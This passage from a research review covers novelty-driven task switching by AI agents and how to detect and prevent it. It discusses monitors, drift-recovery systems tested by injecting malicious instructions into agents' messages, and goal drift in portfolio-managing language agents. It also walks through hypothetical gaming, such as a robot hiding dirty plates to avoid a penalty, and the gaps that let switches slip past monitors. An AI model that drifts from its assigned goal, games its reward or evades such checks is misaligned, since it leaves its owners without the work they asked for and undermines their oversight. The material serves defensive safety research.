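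This separation is useful if the explorer runs only in training and the manufacturer ships only the task policy. The separation doesn't make the explorer safe, and the explorer may spend so much time in the cellar that the task policy learns little about dishes. If the robot keeps exploring in the owner's house, it still spends that time away from its task.

The designer could also limit how much task reward the agent may give up. Caron and colleagues interpret the combined reward as telling the agent to maximise task reward subject to a minimum amount of exploration. This constraint protects exploration. To protect the task, the designer could reverse it and have the robot maximise its bonus subject to a minimum task return. In the two-room example, a minimum average return of 9 allows the robot to choose the cellar 10% of the time, and each time it does, the owner gets no clean dishes.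 A limit on the average therefore suits tasks in which good days can make up for bad ones.

A related system, EIPO, automatically lowers the bonus's weight when exploration is unnecessary and raises it when the agent needs to explore. Forbes and colleagues point out that EIPO requires additional networks and doesn't guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same.

Specific curiosity is the desire to answer one question, such as what is in a parcel by the door. An agent designed around it would earn a bonus for finding the answer and nothing for looking again, so once the robot knew what was in the parcel, it would be free to go back to its dishes. A general novelty bonus would instead send it to the next unfamiliar object.

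If the bonus comes only once, the designer can also compare it with the reward lost to the interruption. Suppose the kitchen is worth 10 points, γ is 0.9, and opening the parcel delays the robot by five steps. The delay reduces the kitchen's value by about 4.1 points, so the robot ignores a parcel worth 2 points and opens one worth 5.

But the designer needs a way to recognise when the robot has its answer. The robot can't answer some questions, such as whether a silent alarm will ever ring. Other questions can follow one another without end. If each coin toss counts as a new question, the robot can keep watching tosses indefinitely, as it would a noisy TV. And if the robot is curious about what is in the study, its curiosity would end only after it had gone in.

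### When the bonus is unnecessary

The designer can also avoid the problem by leaving the bonus out. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) examines when an agent can do without one. It compares two episodic bonuses, E3B and NovelD, with no bonus, using six kinds of neural network, five of them with memory. E3B rewards the agent at every step according to how much an observation differs from earlier ones in the episode. NovelD rewards the agent only the first time it encounters an observation in an episode, and only if that observation is more novel than the previous one.

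One of the tasks, MysteryPath, has an invisible path across a grid. An agent that steps off the path goes back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode, so the agent has to remember which squares were safe. The researchers changed only what the bonus rewarded. The table shows how often RetNet, one of the better memory networks, succeeded at the task itself, averaged over ten training runs. The researchers used the bonus only in training.

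| What the task reward paid for | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 16% | 56% | 53% |
| Progress along the path | 75% | 61% | 78% |
| Stepping onto known squares | 7% | 55% | 53% |

When the agent was rewarded for progress, RetNet did well without a bonus, and adding E3B made it worse. E3B also lowered the success rate of three of the other four memory networks. Rewarding familiar squares just as often didn't help, so a reward's usefulness depends on whether the agent learns from it what to remember, not on how often it comes.

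However, NovelD raised another network, GatedDeltaNet, from 67% to 82% even when the agent was rewarded for progress. In a different task, the agent had to repeat a sequence of symbols and couldn't affect which symbols it saw. Neither bonus made much difference there, because the agent had nothing to explore.

For the household robot, this suggests rewarding each plate it loads before adding a novelty bonus to help it discover that a full dishwasher earns a point. The designer would still have to prevent the robot from repeatedly collecting the plate reward without filling the dishwasher.

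### From the best policy to actual behaviour

A policy-invariant bonus leaves the best policies unchanged, but the agent still has to find one. In another version of MysteryPath, the agent lost 1/128 of a point for each step off the path. An agent that has learned the path can avoid this penalty, so the best policy did not change. Yet without a bonus, the success rate of all six networks fell to zero. The agents stayed on squares they had learned were safe until time ran out.

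Either bonus brought RetNet back to at least 55%, even though neither is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. NovelD did this with a bonus of only about 0.3 times the penalty at each step, so the bonus didn't have to outweigh the penalty for exploring. The penalty's effect depends on the environment, since a similar penalty caused no collapse in another task where agents had no equally safe place to wait.

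The same gap between the best policy and the learned one appeared in Metoyer's DoorKey experiments, where agents with a reset button rarely solved the task, although the best policy still solved it. The gap also appeared with policy-invariant bonuses. In the second DoorKey setting, normalised and unnormalised PBIM have the same optimal policies, but the agent trained with one version reached the goal in about 51 steps, while the agent trained with the other almost never reached it.

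The guarantee also doesn't cover what the agent does while it is learning. Forbes and colleagues ran a harder version of Cliff Walking on a grid 50 squares long. Agents with normalised PBIM did better than agents with no bonus, but no method produced a stable policy, and on average the agents explored for a while and then fell off the cliff. In the two-room example, the potential-based bonus gives the robot 18 points for entering the cellar and subtracts them over the following steps. A robot that has learned about the gain but not the later losses will go in, and the door will lock behind it.

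Even with perfect training, a policy-invariant bonus keeps the agent only to the task as the designer specified it. If the shortest way from the kitchen to the plate cupboard goes through the study, and the task reward doesn't penalize entering that room, the best policy is to go through the study with or without the bonus.

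## How can an unsanctioned switch be detected and prevented?

Even a policy-invariant bonus can leave the household robot free to cut through the study, so the owner or manufacturer also needs ways to detect and stop unsanctioned switches.

### What an operator can log

An agent with a novelty bonus can compute the two values that ADOPS uses, which an outside observer can't see: the task reward the agent expects from now on (V_E) and the bonus it expects (V_I, here already multiplied by its weight β). Burda and colleagues trained their Atari agents with separate outputs for the two. An operator could use these values to calculate the task's share of the expected return, V_E/(V_E + V_I).

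Suppose the robot's log for one evening looks like this:

| Time | Task value | Bonus value | Task's share | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19:00 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 90% | Kitchen |
| 19:10 | 8.8 | 2.2 | 80% | Kitchen |
| 19:20 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 50% | Hall |
| 19:30 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 20% | Cellar |

The task's share falls from 90% to 20% because the robot expects more bonus from the cellar and expects to get back to the plates late, if at all. Both values are predictions of future reward, so the share can start to fall while the robot is still in the kitchen. In this example, an owner who checked the log at 19:10 would have had time to close the cellar door.

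An operator could also add up the rewards the robot has received, but this works badly when task rewards are rare. If the robot earns a point only when the dishwasher is full, the task's share of received rewards is zero until then, even if the robot is loading the dishwasher as it should.

The operator can also record which states the robot visits and compare them with its usual pattern. Suppose it normally spends 80% of an evening in the kitchen, 15% in the hall and 5% in the cellar, but tonight the figures are 20%, 10% and 70%. Half the sum of the absolute differences is 0.65, on a scale where 0 means the same division of time and 1 means no rooms in common. This check doesn't use the rewards, so it also works for a robot with a frozen policy and no bonus. But a record of rooms would miss a switch within the kitchen, such as from loading plates to emptying drawers.

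A single visit to a forbidden room is enough to raise an alarm. The task's share would be of little use for detecting that visit, because it could stay close to 100% while the robot cut through the forbidden study to fetch a plate.

No study appears to have tested these signals as alarms for unsanctioned switches, so their error rates are unknown. Burda and colleagues used the task value to judge that their agents had already collected the game rewards they could reliably get before "dancing with skulls", but the researchers didn't set a threshold or count missed and false alarms.

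### What would cause a false alarm

The task's share also falls when the robot has nearly finished. With one plate left, the task value might be 0.25 and the bonus value still 1.0, which gives a share of 20% even though the robot hasn't moved. An operator should log both values as well as the share. In a system like the one Burda and colleagues describe, where the task return stops at the end of an episode but the bonus return continues, the low share could cause a false alarm in every episode.

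Rescaling the bonus can also change the task's share. Burda and colleagues divided the bonus by a running estimate of how much the intrinsic return varied. If that estimate halved, the bonus value at 19:00 would double and the task's share would drop from 90% to 82%, even if the house and the robot's behaviour stayed the same.

The share also depends on the discount factors, so a threshold that suits one system may be useless in another. In their main comparisons, Burda and colleagues used 0.999 for the task and 0.99 for the bonus. A steady reward of 1 per step is worth 1,000 with the first factor and 100 with the second, so an agent that received equal rewards from both sources would have a task share of 91%.

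Some systems set the task aside on purpose. *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (2019) gives the agent a separate policy for the bonus and lets it explore for set intervals during training. In one simulated 3D maze, the agent could collect nearby apples worth 0.05 each or travel to a distant reward of 1. Only the agent with scheduled exploration learned to reach the large reward in every run, because the apples didn't distract it during those intervals. An alarm based on the task's share would have gone off during the same intervals, even though the switches were intended.

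An operator could reduce false alarms by having the alarm trigger only when several signs appear together, such as a rising bonus value, a change of location and plates still on the table. But the alarm would then miss more real switches, including those that happen within the kitchen.

### Checking each step against a plan

Agents built on large language models usually have no novelty bonus to log, but they leave a record of their reasoning and actions. Two monitoring systems from 2026 use such records to look for drift, or departures from the assigned plan or goal. Both were tested on drift with causes other than novelty, so the results are only indirect evidence about novelty-driven switching.

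*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LivePlan, which monitors agents that repair software faults. Each agent has instructions to find the fault, reproduce it, write a patch and test the patch. LivePlan converts the agent's actions into a graph and a sequence of these phases, then uses fixed rules to look for ten kinds of drift.

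LivePlan checks the agent's proposed action before it runs. It can block the action for five kinds of drift: patching before finding the fault, finishing without a patch, submitting an untested patch, and looping in either thought or action. When it blocks an action, it gives the agent advice and has it propose another action, but it blocks at most five times in a row so that the work doesn't stall. The other five kinds of drift are repeating an earlier action and spending too long in any of the four phases. For these, LivePlan lets the action run and advises the agent afterwards.

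"Too long" means more than seven consecutive steps in one phase. Liu and colleagues chose this limit from runs without LivePlan, where the longest phase averaged 5.64 steps in successful runs and 7.61 in failed ones. These averages are close together, so some runs that are going well will also exceed the limit.

The advice is either a standard message or a suggestion from a second, stronger language model. Liu and colleagues tested the parts separately on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult, real software faults. The table shows the percentage of faults repaired.

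| Model doing the repairs | No monitor | Monitor with standard messages | Stronger model every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8 | 25.0 | 28.8 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2 | 18.9 | 26.1 | 28.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 58.0 |

LivePlan added 5.0 to 11.2 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, an easier collection. The stronger model's advice cost an average of $0.01 to $0.06 per fault.

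The monitor with standard messages added just 1.7 to 5.8 points, so much of LivePlan's gain depended on help from the stronger model. Timing also mattered. When the stronger model intervened every five steps, the three agents together failed on 44 faults that they had repaired without help, compared with 11 under LivePlan. Liu and colleagues attribute nearly all of LivePlan's losses to agents that didn't follow correct advice. They recommend that future studies repeat each comparison several times, because the same agent can act differently on each run.

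LivePlan is less useful as an alarm. It called on the stronger model in 83% of MiniMax-M2.5's runs, although this agent could repair 52.5% of the faults without a monitor. LivePlan must therefore have called on the stronger model for at least 35% of the faults when the agent could have repaired them alone. That is acceptable when the intervention is only advice, but an owner who was alerted each time would soon start ignoring the alerts.

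Its rules would also catch only some novelty-driven switches. Several detect repetition, which a novelty bonus discourages. An agent that kept opening unfamiliar files would eventually exceed the limit for searching, and one that gave up without producing a patch would break the plan. But an agent that explored for six steps, did a little work and explored again might not trigger either rule.

### Repairing the damage after drift

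A monitor that acts too late must also deal with what the agent has already done. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, train a small language model for this job. A separate detector first has to supply the step at which it suspects the drift began. The small model then works backwards from there:

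1. It judges whether the step fits the original task.
2. If not, it lists any changes the agent made, such as sending an email or deleting a file.
3. It looks up the relevant software documentation and judges whether each change is reversible.
4. It moves back one step and repeats the process until it finds several steps in a row that fit the task.
5. If the agent only read information, the system restores the conversation to a point before the drift. If the agent changed anything, the system calls a human.

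The tests used AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps for email, music, payments and similar tasks. El Hamraoui and colleagues caused the drift by inserting a malicious instruction into the agent's message history. In some tests the instruction appeared only once. In others it stayed in the environment, for example in a mailbox the agent would read again, so the recovery system also had to warn the agent about it. The table shows the percentage of goals the agent met, with 40 tasks in each setting.

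| | GPT-4o, instruction appears once | GPT-4o, instruction remains | GPT-4o-mini, instruction remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | 35.3 | 42.5 | 20.0 |
| Drift without recovery | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recovery by the trained small model | 27.5 | 35.0 | 7.5 |
| Recovery by the agent's own model | 32.5 | 45.0 | 12.5 |

The small model recovered most of the lost performance with GPT-4o but much less with the weaker agent, which often failed to use the warning. The 45.0% result is higher than the result without drift, a difference El Hamraoui and colleagues attribute to chance variation in a small test.

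Another detector has to detect a switch before the system can respond, so these results don't show that the system can detect one itself. They also cover only drift in which the agent read information, so the decision to call a human about a harmful change has not been tested end to end.

Restoring an earlier state could backfire if the robot receives a novelty bonus. Suppose the robot has visited the cellar 100 times and the bonus has fallen from 1 to 0.1. If the recovery system resets the robot's visit counts along with the rest of its memory, the bonus returns to 1 and the robot has the same reason to go down again. The system would have to restore the robot's plan but keep its visit counts.

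### Why a fixed penalty is weak

An obvious way to prevent a switch is to charge for it. Suppose the robot gets a bonus of 1/√n for its nth visit to the study and loses 0.2 points each time. The visit still pays as long as:

1/√n > 0.2, which means n < 25

The robot therefore gains from each of its first 24 visits. Together they earn about 8.4 points of bonus and incur 4.8 in penalties, so breaking the rule yields a net gain of about 3.6 points. If loading plates earns 0.05 a step, going to the study is better than loading plates for the first 15 visits. If the bonus has twice the weight, the robot gains from 99 forbidden visits instead of 24. If the study has ten drawers with separate tallies, and the penalty for opening one is 0.2, the robot gains from 240 openings.

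In this example, a penalty of more than 1 would deter even the first visit, but the designer can only know this because the largest possible bonus can be calculated from the formula. The designer may not know how large a prediction-error bonus could become, and if the system rescales its bonus, a penalty that was large enough can become too small. An extremely large penalty may make the agent stop exploring, as happened in the invisible-path experiments.

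The agent may also have to break the rule before it learns about the penalty. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) makes a similar point about safe exploration in general. Penalties discourage an agent from repeating dangerous behaviour but don't directly restrict what it does while exploring, so they reduce mistakes without ruling them out.

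### Replacing the penalty with a limit

A constrained Markov decision process keeps harm separate from reward. At each step, the agent receives a reward and also a cost, c. The designer sets a budget d, and the agent must solve this problem:

maximise the expected return, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

The total cost is usually discounted in the same way as the return. If each step in the study has a cost of 1 and the budget is zero, a policy with any chance of entering the study exceeds the budget, however large the bonus there is.

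A budget above zero limits only the average, like the minimum task return in the two-room example. A budget of 0.1 visits per evening therefore lets the robot into the study on one evening in ten. Discounting creates another loophole. With a cost of 1 per step in the study, γ = 0.9 and a budget of 0.01, the robot can move into the study permanently after 66 steps, because the discounted costs from then on total less than 0.01. The designer can avoid this by using an undiscounted cost over a fixed period or by making the rule apply to every state.

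Writing down the limit also doesn't guarantee that a learning agent will stay within it. Some methods enforce a limit by turning it back into a penalty and raising that penalty whenever the agent exceeds the limit. Suppose the penalty for entering the study starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.1 after each visit. By the fourth visit, the penalty and the bonus are both 0.5, so the bonus exceeds the penalty for only three visits, compared with 24 under the fixed penalty. The rising penalty greatly reduces the number of visits but doesn't prevent the first three.

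*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) identifies another reason these agents break limits during training. The agent has to estimate future costs, and it tends to choose the action with the lowest estimate. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 0.5, but each estimate is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. The lower estimate is 0.45 on average, so the agent regularly judges its choice to be safer than it is. Gao and colleagues compared estimated costs with averages over 1,000 episodes for two established methods and found consistent underestimation in several simulated environments.

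One remedy, nearly the reverse of a novelty bonus, is to have the agent store the unsafe states it has visited and add a penalty when it approaches a similar one. In tests, this significantly reduced safety violations, while task performance stayed comparable to that of other methods. But the memory starts empty, so it offers no protection against the agent's first visit to an unsafe state.

### Handing control to a safe policy

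To prevent the first violation, the agent needs some knowledge of danger before it explores. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues provide this by training a safety policy in simulation. A second policy then learns to reach randomly chosen places, and the safety policy takes over when the risk gets too high.

They tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole and on a simulated drone. Tipping too far or leaving a permitted area counted as a mistake, so these tests resemble the forbidden study more closely than most of the experiments described so far. The tests included no novelty bonus.

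At each step, the system estimates how long the safety policy would take to return the machine to a stable state, averaging over the worst 10% of predicted outcomes. On the cart, the safety policy took over when this estimate exceeded 70 steps and handed control back when it fell below 30. It also took over if the machine came too close to a boundary.

With the safer method, the worst of 12 cart runs had 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps, and the worst of nine drone runs had seven in a million steps. Some runs had none. An ordinary learner made far more mistakes, but it reached about 98% of its goals on the cart, compared with 70% for the safer method. On the drone, the success rates were similar.

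When Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues set both cart thresholds to 30 steps, the cart made no mistakes in any run but reached few of its goals. With the original settings, every cart mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the system had detected the danger too late. Results also depended heavily on the safety policy. One led to no mistakes in three runs, while another led to more than 25 in its worst run.

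This method has no formal guarantee. It needs a simulator that can start from any state, a measure of how close the machine is to a mistake, and an environment that behaves much the same everywhere. The last condition may hold for a drone in open air, but a robot that has learned to balance on a kitchen floor may be unable to recover on the cellar stairs.

SOOPER, the method that Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) present in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, does have a guarantee, and it also includes an exploration bonus. It starts with a cautious fallback policy, which the designer can train in simulation or from existing data. Before each action, it checks whether:

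cost so far + worst-case cost of this action followed by the fallback policy < d

The agent may take an action if the cost already used plus the action's worst-case future cost stays within the budget. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over. Suppose the budget is 1 and a robot has already used 0.4. Ignoring the discount, it may take an action with a worst-case future cost of 0.5, but not one with a cost of 0.7.

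The bonus rewards the agent for going where its model of the environment is uncertain, and it applies when the agent plans during training. In these plans, the episode ends whenever the fallback policy would take over, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would earn. This encourages the agent to find safe behaviour that does better than the fallback. The bonus influences which action the agent proposes but isn't part of the safety check, so even a bonus of 1,000 can't get a visit that exceeds the budget past the check.

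Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. The proof assumes that:

- random disturbances follow a normal distribution;
- the environment, rewards and costs change smoothly, with known limits on how quickly they can change;
- the agent's range of plausible models contains the true one with high probability;
- the fallback policy is safe under every model the agent considers plausible at the start.

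The agents in the experiments estimated their uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, so the proof doesn't directly cover them. They still stayed within their limits throughout training on five simulated tasks where the physics differed from what the fallback policy had learned. Wendl and colleagues also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the car stayed within its limit and ended up earning about twice as much reward as the fallback policy.

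This is good evidence that an agent can seek new information without breaking a limit, at least when the environment resets before each training episode. Wendl and colleagues leave two harder problems for future work: guarantees that cover particular states, and learning in one continuous run without resets. A household robot that must never enter the study would need both.

### Doing nothing, or asking someone

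Sometimes the designer has no fallback policy that works everywhere, but the agent can still decline to act. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study this choice in a simple mathematical model where, in each round, the agent sees a situation and either follows an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while acting gives a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit.

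The agent has a policy known to work in one familiar situation, and rewards are known to change gradually as situations become less familiar. Over T rounds, the agent treats situations within a distance of ln T from the familiar one as safe enough to learn from. It divides this region into small cells and acts in each one until the evidence shows that acting there is harmful. It always abstains outside the region, whereas a novelty bonus would draw an agent toward those unfamiliar situations.

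Liaw and Plaut measure performance by regret, the reward an agent loses compared with always making the better choice. They prove that the average regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds, T, grows, if situations arise independently from a fixed distribution. The main part of the total regret grows roughly as T^((n+1)/(n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. The exponent rises from 0.75 with two features to about 0.95 with 20, so an agent facing situations with many features improves very slowly.

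They also prove two limits on what any agent can do. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough that their average distance is infinite, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no agent can guarantee that its average regret will approach zero, because it can't find out whether acting is good without risking disaster.

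The household robot doesn't fit the model well, because its own movements determine what it sees next. Once it has gone down to the cellar, every situation may be unfamiliar. The guarantee also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is false if the robot has left the kitchen tap running.

The agent could also ask a person, usually called a mentor. Liaw and Plaut cite several earlier papers that prove performance guarantees for agents that can ask a mentor a limited number of questions, even where mistakes are permanent. Without a mentor or some other source of information, an agent facing two untried buttons, one with an unlimited benefit and the other with an unlimited loss, could only guess which to press.

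Asking for help requires a competent mentor who is available when the agent needs one, which may be impractical for large numbers of deployed systems. But for unsanctioned switches, a mentor has an advantage over the other safeguards, because the owner can tell the robot whether it has permission to enter the study, which its sensors can't measure. The robot still has to recognise that it should ask. If it asks only when something is unfamiliar, it won't ask before entering a study it already knows well.

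### What the designer has to specify

Most of these safeguards depend on decisions the designer makes before the agent starts. To keep the robot out of the study, the designer needs a cost for being there and a sensor that detects where the study begins. If the owner sometimes allows the robot in to clean, the cost must also depend on whether it currently has permission. The designer must also set a limit on the total cost and decide what the robot should do when it reaches that limit. The right action may depend on where the robot is, since it makes sense to turn back at the study door but may not make sense to stop halfway up the stairs.

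A limit on physical harm, such as falls and breakages, addresses only two of the five conditions under which a switch can do harm: novelty near danger and, in part, irreversible damage. In the earlier two-room example, the novelty bonus in the cellar is larger than the task reward in the kitchen, but the cellar may contain nothing dangerous. The robot can then spend every evening there without a single fall or breakage while the dishes pile up, because the limit doesn't change the combined reward that made the cellar attractive.

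SOOPER's guarantee has the same limitation. SOOPER keeps the specified cost within budget, and its convergence result applies to whatever reward the designer specified. If that reward included a permanent bonus for visiting the cellar, the agent would learn to visit it safely.

To keep the robot at work, the designer needs a separate requirement for the task, such as a minimum task return or a limit on time away. For example, the designer could count each step the robot takes outside the kitchen while plates remain on the table, and allow at most 30 per evening. Trips to the charger would need an exemption, or a low battery could force the robot to exceed the limit.

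Even this rule catches only the behavior it measures. The robot could explore the kitchen drawers for an hour without using any of its budget. A limit on the time between plates would catch that, but it would also catch a robot carefully scraping a burnt pan. If the robot judges from its camera whether any plates remain, it could stop the penalty by putting the dirty plates in a cupboard before going down to the cellar.

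## Do agents built on language models switch tasks for novelty?

Agents built on language models leave their tasks, but no experiment appears to have shown one leaving to seek novelty. Most of these agents have no novelty bonus. When developers add one, they usually add it in training, where it rewards unusual text rather than new places or activities.

### What counts as new in a text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When developers train it by reinforcement learning, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added. The reward usually comes at the end, for example when the model answers a maths problem correctly. In their survey of this kind of training, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that all the randomness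 in it comes from the model's own choices. While the model only writes text, it has nothing to learn about how its environment responds, so a novelty bonus has to be based on the model's own output.

Designers can measure novelty at several scales. Some methods treat improbable tokens as novel. Others assess the whole trajectory, or full chain of reasoning. MERCI keeps pseudo-counts of reasoning chains to discourage repetition, while i-MENTOR uses prediction error but applies it only to chains that end in a wrong answer. A designer could also judge novelty by the final answer alone, so that ten derivations of the same number counted as one, but none of the methods in the survey's comparison does this.

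Yang and colleagues warn that a model can raise its token-level score by writing incoherent text. They consider it an open question whether scores for whole trajectories reliably measure meaningful novelty.

### A bonus for surprising answers

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, added a bonus of this kind to training on maths problems. They first tried converting each chain of reasoning into a list of numbers, assigning the list to one of many cells and counting the visits to each cell. Most chains landed in the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts barely distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

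They then used the model's own probabilities. For an answer of T tokens, the bonus is the average surprise per token:

B = −(1/T) Σ ln(probability of each token)

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/2, the bonus is about 0.69. If it writes nonsense in which every token has a probability of 1/1,000, the bonus is about 6.9. Training on an unusual but correct answer makes that answer more probable, so its bonus fades. But a model that spread its choices evenly over 1,000 words would act as its own noisy TV, and would get a bonus of 6.9 every time because no word would become more likely than the others.

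A single unlikely token can also raise the bonus substantially. In a 100-token answer where every token has a probability of 0.9, the bonus is about 0.11. Replacing one token with a one-in-a-billion token raises it to about 0.31. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) uses a similar curiosity reward and adds a penalty to keep a few such tokens from dominating the reward.

Dai and colleagues cap the bonus instead:

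total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

Here r is the reward for correctness, α scales the bonus, κ sets the cap, and ω is a weight that typically shrinks during training. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, κ is 4 and ω is 1. The bonus can't exceed 0.25, so a wrong answer, however novel, scores no more than −0.75, well below any correct one.

The bonus still favours some wrong answers over others. Dai and colleagues prove that it raises the probability of correct answers proportionally more when they are surprising, and lowers the probability of wrong answers more when they are confident. This discourages confident mistakes, as they intended, but it also means that a nonsensical wrong answer loses less probability than a sensible one.

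This could matter most on problems the model can't solve. GRPO, one of the study's training algorithms, generates several answers to each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all four answers are wrong, and three score −0.90 while the strangest scores −0.75. After the division, the strangest answer is reinforced as strongly as a lone correct answer among three wrong ones normally would be. Reducing ω doesn't help until the bonus is almost zero, because the standard deviation shrinks with the bonus. This problem is inferred from the formulas and not from an observed failure. Discarding problems for which none of the generated answers is correct would avoid it, and GRPO's penalty for moving away from the original model also discourages nonsense.

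Dai and colleagues also use a bonus for disagreement among several estimates of future reward. Their method scored about 3 percentage points higher than standard training on AIME, a difficult American maths competition, which is roughly one more correct answer out of the year's 30 problems. Yang and colleagues found no study that compares such methods on a shared benchmark.

The experiment also can't show a task switch, because each problem is a separate episode and the model has no other activity to move to. Once training ends, the model no longer receives the bonus.

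### Choosing goals by predicted progress

The language agent in *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) more closely resembles the robots that chose their own activities. It learns in Little-Zoo, a small text-only world where every goal is a sentence. The system picks each goal based on learning progress, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

With a large number of goals, it takes too long to keep testing the agent on each one. Updating the estimate for a goal only when the agent practises it is cheaper, but misses progress that carries over from similar goals. MAGELLAN instead predicts success from the wording of the goal:

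1. The system records the agent's recent goals and whether it reached them.
2. A second version of the agent's language model learns from these records to predict the probability of success for any goal.
3. The system keeps older copies of this predictor.
4. The learning progress for a goal is the absolute difference between the current prediction and an older one.
5. The system chooses goals in proportion to their progress, apart from a share of random choices that falls from 100% to 20% during training.

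If a household robot used this method and practised folding blue towels, its predicted success at folding red ones might rise from 0.3 to 0.5. The learning progress for red towels would be 0.2, even if the robot had never touched one. In the Playground Experiment, by contrast, the estimate for a neglected activity stayed the same until the robot tried it again.

Gaven and colleagues report that their agent mastered every goal in Little-Zoo, whereas earlier methods failed unless an expert had sorted the goals into groups. The agent did switch tasks based on learning progress, but every switch was allowed, because all the goals were on its list and nobody was waiting for it to finish a particular one. The part of the system that acts is rewarded only for the current goal, so it has no incentive to abandon that goal halfway through.

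### Agents that ignore what they find

Language agents without an intrinsic reward may show little interest even in discoveries that would help them. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested this by placing a complete solution to each task in the agent's environment. The solution was a script in the working directory for command-line tasks and software faults, and for AppWorld it was a command documented in the help text as returning the complete solution.

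The experiment used three language models, with ten attempts per task. A discovery meant the solution appeared in the output of a command the agent ran. An interaction meant the agent then ran a command that referred to the solution, for example to read the file. The last two columns show how often gpt-oss-120b, one of the three models, completed the task.

| Benchmark | Discovered the solution | Interacted with it | Success without the solution | Success with it available |
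|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software faults) | 53–98% | 6–17% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | over 90% | at most 6.3% | 40.5% | 43.1% |

In 97.54% of AppWorld runs, gpt-oss-120b saw help text describing a command that would complete the task. It called the command in 0.53% of runs and usually kept doing the task step by step.

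Several changes raised interaction rates. With more reasoning, gpt-oss-120b's rate rose from 11% to 37% on Terminal-Bench but stayed near zero on AppWorld. Removing a special file-editing tool roughly doubled interaction rates on software faults. Instructions to investigate every discovered file also helped. The prompt that worked best with the solutions present also worked best on the original Terminal-Bench.

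Narrow training had the opposite effect. A model trained on AppWorld tasks solved more of them on the first attempt than one trained on a broader set (44.2% against 34.5%). But the narrowly trained model interacted with the solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%) and solved fewer tasks within ten attempts (65.8% against 69.0%).

Engländer and colleagues conclude that the agents lack environmental curiosity, meaning the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. The interaction rate alone can't establish why an agent leaves a solution file unused, since it might also do so because it considers using the file cheating. The curiosity they measured also serves the assigned task, so an agent could have plenty of it without switching tasks, or lack it and still be drawn to unrelated novelty.

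### Is varied output a form of curiosity?

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026) argue that running commands and trying several approaches isn't enough to make a language agent curious. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so the same text produces the same probabilities for the next token. Sampling more randomly, generating more candidate answers or adding documents can change what the agent does but doesn't improve a model of its environment.

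They would call an agent curious only if it:

- predicts how its environment will respond to its actions;
- improves those predictions from what it observes during the episode;
- chooses actions partly because it expects to learn from them;
- keeps what it has learned after the observations have left its context, the text it can currently read.

They add a further requirement for open-ended curiosity, which is that the agent must also choose what to investigate.

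Suppose two agents are studying a new material. One generates many hypotheses and tests them in no particular order. The other predicts what each possible experiment would show under each hypothesis, then runs the most informative experiment. Both behave in varied ways, but only the second acts in order to learn.

By this standard, Dai and colleagues' perplexity bonus isn't curiosity, because it depends on the model's own text. Amayuelas and colleagues say that a system called WorldLLM meets the standard. It keeps written hypotheses about its environment, revises them as it acts, and chooses actions using an intrinsic reward based on those hypotheses. In that system, prediction error worked better as a reward than learning progress, which was hard to estimate.

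One objection is that a model's predictions can improve as its context fills with observations, even though its weights don't change. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may count as learning during the episode. They reply that the improvement doesn't by itself make the agent choose actions for what it would learn from them, and that it is lost once the observations leave the context.

Their requirement of lasting memory seems too strict for studying task switching. A robot that left the dishes to investigate the cellar would have abandoned its work even if it later forgot the cellar. They also acknowledge that a language model might contain a predictive component that outsiders can't see, so the right conclusion is that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in the system, not that the system lacks it.

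### Drifting towards a different goal

Language agents can leave a task for reasons unrelated to novelty. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in a simulation where four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, managed a stock portfolio. The agents had instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and then received news and emails that favoured the other goal.

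The main score is the drop in the share of the budget that went into suitable stocks, compared with a run without pressure. A drop from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. After 30 trading quarters, agents with a plain statement of their goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. A stronger instruction to pursue only the assigned goal greatly reduced the drift.

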